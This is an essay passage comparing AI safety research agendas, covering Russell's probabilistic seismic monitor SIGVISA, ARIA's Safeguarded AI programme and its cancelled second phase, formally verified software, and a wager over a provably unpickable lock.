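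In the 2024 talk, Russell said his field was not ready to tell people to throw away ChatGPT and buy one of its systems instead. He was speaking of assistance games, where he reported some progress, including a system that could work out what a player of the video game Minecraft was trying to build and help with it. Of his proposals, the formal oracle seems closest to practice, since programs that search for valid proofs already exist. However, a system that only proves theorems could not do most of what customers now buy AI for.

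### A probabilistic seismic monitor

The best evidence that explicit probabilistic models can be useful for serious problems comes from nuclear arms control. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty provides for a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions, mainly from the seismic waves they produce. Russell's group developed NET-VISA, a probabilistic monitor for this network, and a related system called SIGVISA. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Russell, 2017) describes SIGVISA as a model of how events in the ground produce the signals that each sensor records. Its hidden variables represent physical quantities, such as a wave's arrival time and strength at a station. SIGVISA uses the recordings to infer which events probably caused them.

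Most monitoring software first decides at each station whether a wave has arrived, and then looks for events that explain these detections. SIGVISA uses the raw signal, so it can combine traces that are too faint to count as detections. Suppose ten stations each record a slight disturbance at the moment when waves from a particular place would arrive, and that each disturbance is three times as likely if an event occurred there as if it did not. If the odds of an event were 1 to 10,000 beforehand, one station raises them only to 3 to 10,000. All ten multiply them by 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, which gives odds of about 5.9 to 1 and a probability of about 86%. (The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that noise at one station is independent of noise at the others.)

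The model can also learn how rock along a particular path distorts a signal. One station's recordings of five events at the North Korean test site look very similar because the waves travelled through the same rock. A faint new signal with that shape is therefore evidence that it came from the same place.

SIGVISA is a good example of what Russell wants from a component. Seismologists can question each assumption and see which arrivals support each event the system reports. Its task also has advantages that many others lack, because the physics of seismic waves is well understood and earthquakes are common enough to provide plenty of data. Ammann sets much the same conditions for GS AI. SIGVISA only interprets signals and does not choose actions, so it cannot show whether an agent assembled from many such components would remain understandable.

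Russell's fellowship project was meant to take that further step. Schmidt Sciences calls it an "alternative bet" to deep learning and lists five papers from 2023 and 2024 among its results. SMCP3 is directly about probabilistic programs. It concerns sequential Monte Carlo, a method that keeps many candidate explanations and, as data arrive, copies those that fit well and drops those that fit badly. The other papers cover signs of look-ahead in a chess-playing neural network, a way of generating programs, what agents need to know to coordinate, and the theory of reinforcement learning. The papers may be useful pieces, but none of their titles mentions a complete agent or the theory of component-based design that the project promised.

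Goldhaber and Omohundro's list includes a library of formal descriptions of the popular methods in probabilistic programming and machine learning, with proven bounds on how they behave. A well-founded agent would need something like it. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would produce such a library with useful bounds, because graphics processors can give slightly different results each time they run a program and computers store numbers in several formats. Designers could avoid some of this difficulty by using ordinary processors, though programs would run more slowly.

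### ARIA's programme

GS AI has much more funding. ARIA gives the budget of its Safeguarded AI programme as £59 million, so the £18 million it moved from machine learning to tools is nearly a third of that.

The programme's original director, David Dalrymple, explained that decision in the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think he would probably select none of the teams applying for the machine-learning work, and ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection. Dalrymple said his conviction in the programme's vision had not changed. He has since become the programme's technical adviser.

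ARIA later cancelled a planned second phase of projects in which AI would control real equipment under quantitative safety guarantees. The first-phase projects will run to completion, and a few may receive extensions. According to ARIA, the demonstrations were meant to offer a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service, but rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper is hard to sell if customers can already get the same AI without one. This problem resembles Hatfield-Dodds's point about competition and has little to do with whether anyone can write the proofs.

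One first-phase team, SAILS, studies drug companies' supply chains. It has interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, built a library and mathematical models of their processes, and identified the most promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test products. This is sensible groundwork, but ARIA does not report a working system with a safety guarantee.

Most of the money now goes to tools that would let large numbers of AI agents write models and proofs for people to check. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the basis of modern databases. The tools are meant to represent systems that combine software, physical motion, chance and neural networks. She accepts that proving directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be feasible, and suggests neural certificates instead. A second network learns a function that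 assigns a number to each state of the grid, like the energy of a weight on a spring. If a checker can show that the number falls at every step until the grid is back to normal, the grid is stable, and nobody needs to understand how either network works. Finding such a function is hard, but checking it should be much easier.

Ammann is more guarded about science. For models of the climate, epidemics or the economy, she writes that the aim of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". A model of an epidemic can be free of contradictions and still be wrong about how the disease spreads, so consistency alone could not support the kind of guarantee that the GS AI paper describes. This is a substantial concession to Dickson, because several of the threats he worries about are in this area.

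### Verified software first

ARIA's first target is cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose communications have moved from dedicated wires to the internet. In a funding call that closed on 1 July 2026, ARIA sought teams to build and verify critical components and other teams to attack them. HACMS, an American military research programme, is a good precedent. According to Ammann, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by hired testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The proofs covered only the software, so they did not establish that the helicopter as a whole was safe to fly.

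The following table compares how much of a complete demonstration each project supplies.

| Project | Explicit model of its surroundings | Proof of safety | Advanced AI inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGVISA | Yes, of seismic waves | None reported | No |
| HACMS helicopter | No | Yes, for parts of the software | No |
| SAILS | Yes, of supply chains | None reported | None reported |

Optimism about software is widespread. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that provably safe systems would "soon be technically feasible", and Tegmark has since helped to measure how well AI writes verified programs. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that formal methods have come within practical reach in the past five years, and notes that Amazon's cloud business uses Lean to verify the language its customers use to write access rules. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* says that tens to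 hundreds of millions of dollars of venture capital are flowing into the field.

Some predictions were too optimistic. In 2024 Goldhaber and Omohundro sketched a scenario for 2025 in which a specially trained version of Meta's Llama 4 would rewrite the world's code and the code's vulnerabilities would "rapidly disappear". In May 2026 Ammann still described a growing gap between how fast AI writes software and how fast anyone can verify it.

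People also disagree about how much verified software would do for AI safety. Hatfield-Dodds called better software security welcome but "not really an AI safety agenda". Another commenter replied that security and AI safety are inseparable, because thieves could steal a powerful AI from a laboratory with poor security. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, an essay from October 2025, quotes a researcher whose plan for surviving advanced AI relies heavily on SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers, and who wanted to be sure it wasn't broken. Secure software would support both agendas, since Russell also wants verified foundations, but it wouldn't provide a model of the world for either.

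Bengio, a co-author of the GS AI paper, has since focused on Scientist AI, which falls somewhere between the two agendas because it combines a neural network with explicit statements.

### The unpickable lock

The commenter who thought it unfair to call GS AI vaporware in early 2025 also pointed out that nobody he knew of had promised major projects for 2024, and that several researchers planned to do conceptual work first and wait for better AI tools. His reply was fair then, but it is weaker in October 2026 because the largest programme has cancelled the phase that was supposed to produce physical demonstrations.

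Hatfield-Dodds and Goldhaber have an open bet on a project listed in *Provably Safe AI*, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". He predicted that nobody would attempt it, or that the lock would be badly designed, badly made or picked. Goldhaber staked $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet if, by the end of 2026, nobody has produced a formally verified lock design that rules out mechanical picking and made at least three matching locks. The design has to allow at least a thousand different keys and be available to lock-pickers in advance. If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick them. Hatfield-Dodds wins if any attempt succeeds, and Goldhaber wins if there are credible attempts and all of them fail. If no expert makes a credible attempt,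 or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each gives half his stake to charity.

At these odds, Goldhaber gains on average if his chance of winning is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. By accepting, he showed that he thought the project possible, but he need not have expected it to succeed. Hatfield-Dodds must have put the chance below 9%.

The specification is again a large part of the problem. One participant wanted to rule out a robot arm that takes the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket, and another thought defining "pick" would be among the hardest parts of the proof. A reader commenting under Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026), about a different lock billed as unpickable, similarly argued that anything that operates a lock changes something inside it that a sensitive enough instrument could detect, so a lock can be unpickable only against a limited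 amount of effort.

If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried, the result will be better evidence about funding and interest than about physics. A lock that survived would be much stronger evidence, because skilled people would have tried to break a real object and its proof together. It would support GS AI's claim that engineers can model a physical device well enough to guarantee something about it, but it would lend less support to well-founded AI, whose main difficulty is building an agent that can think. The bet remains open because its first deadline, 31 December 2026, has not passed.
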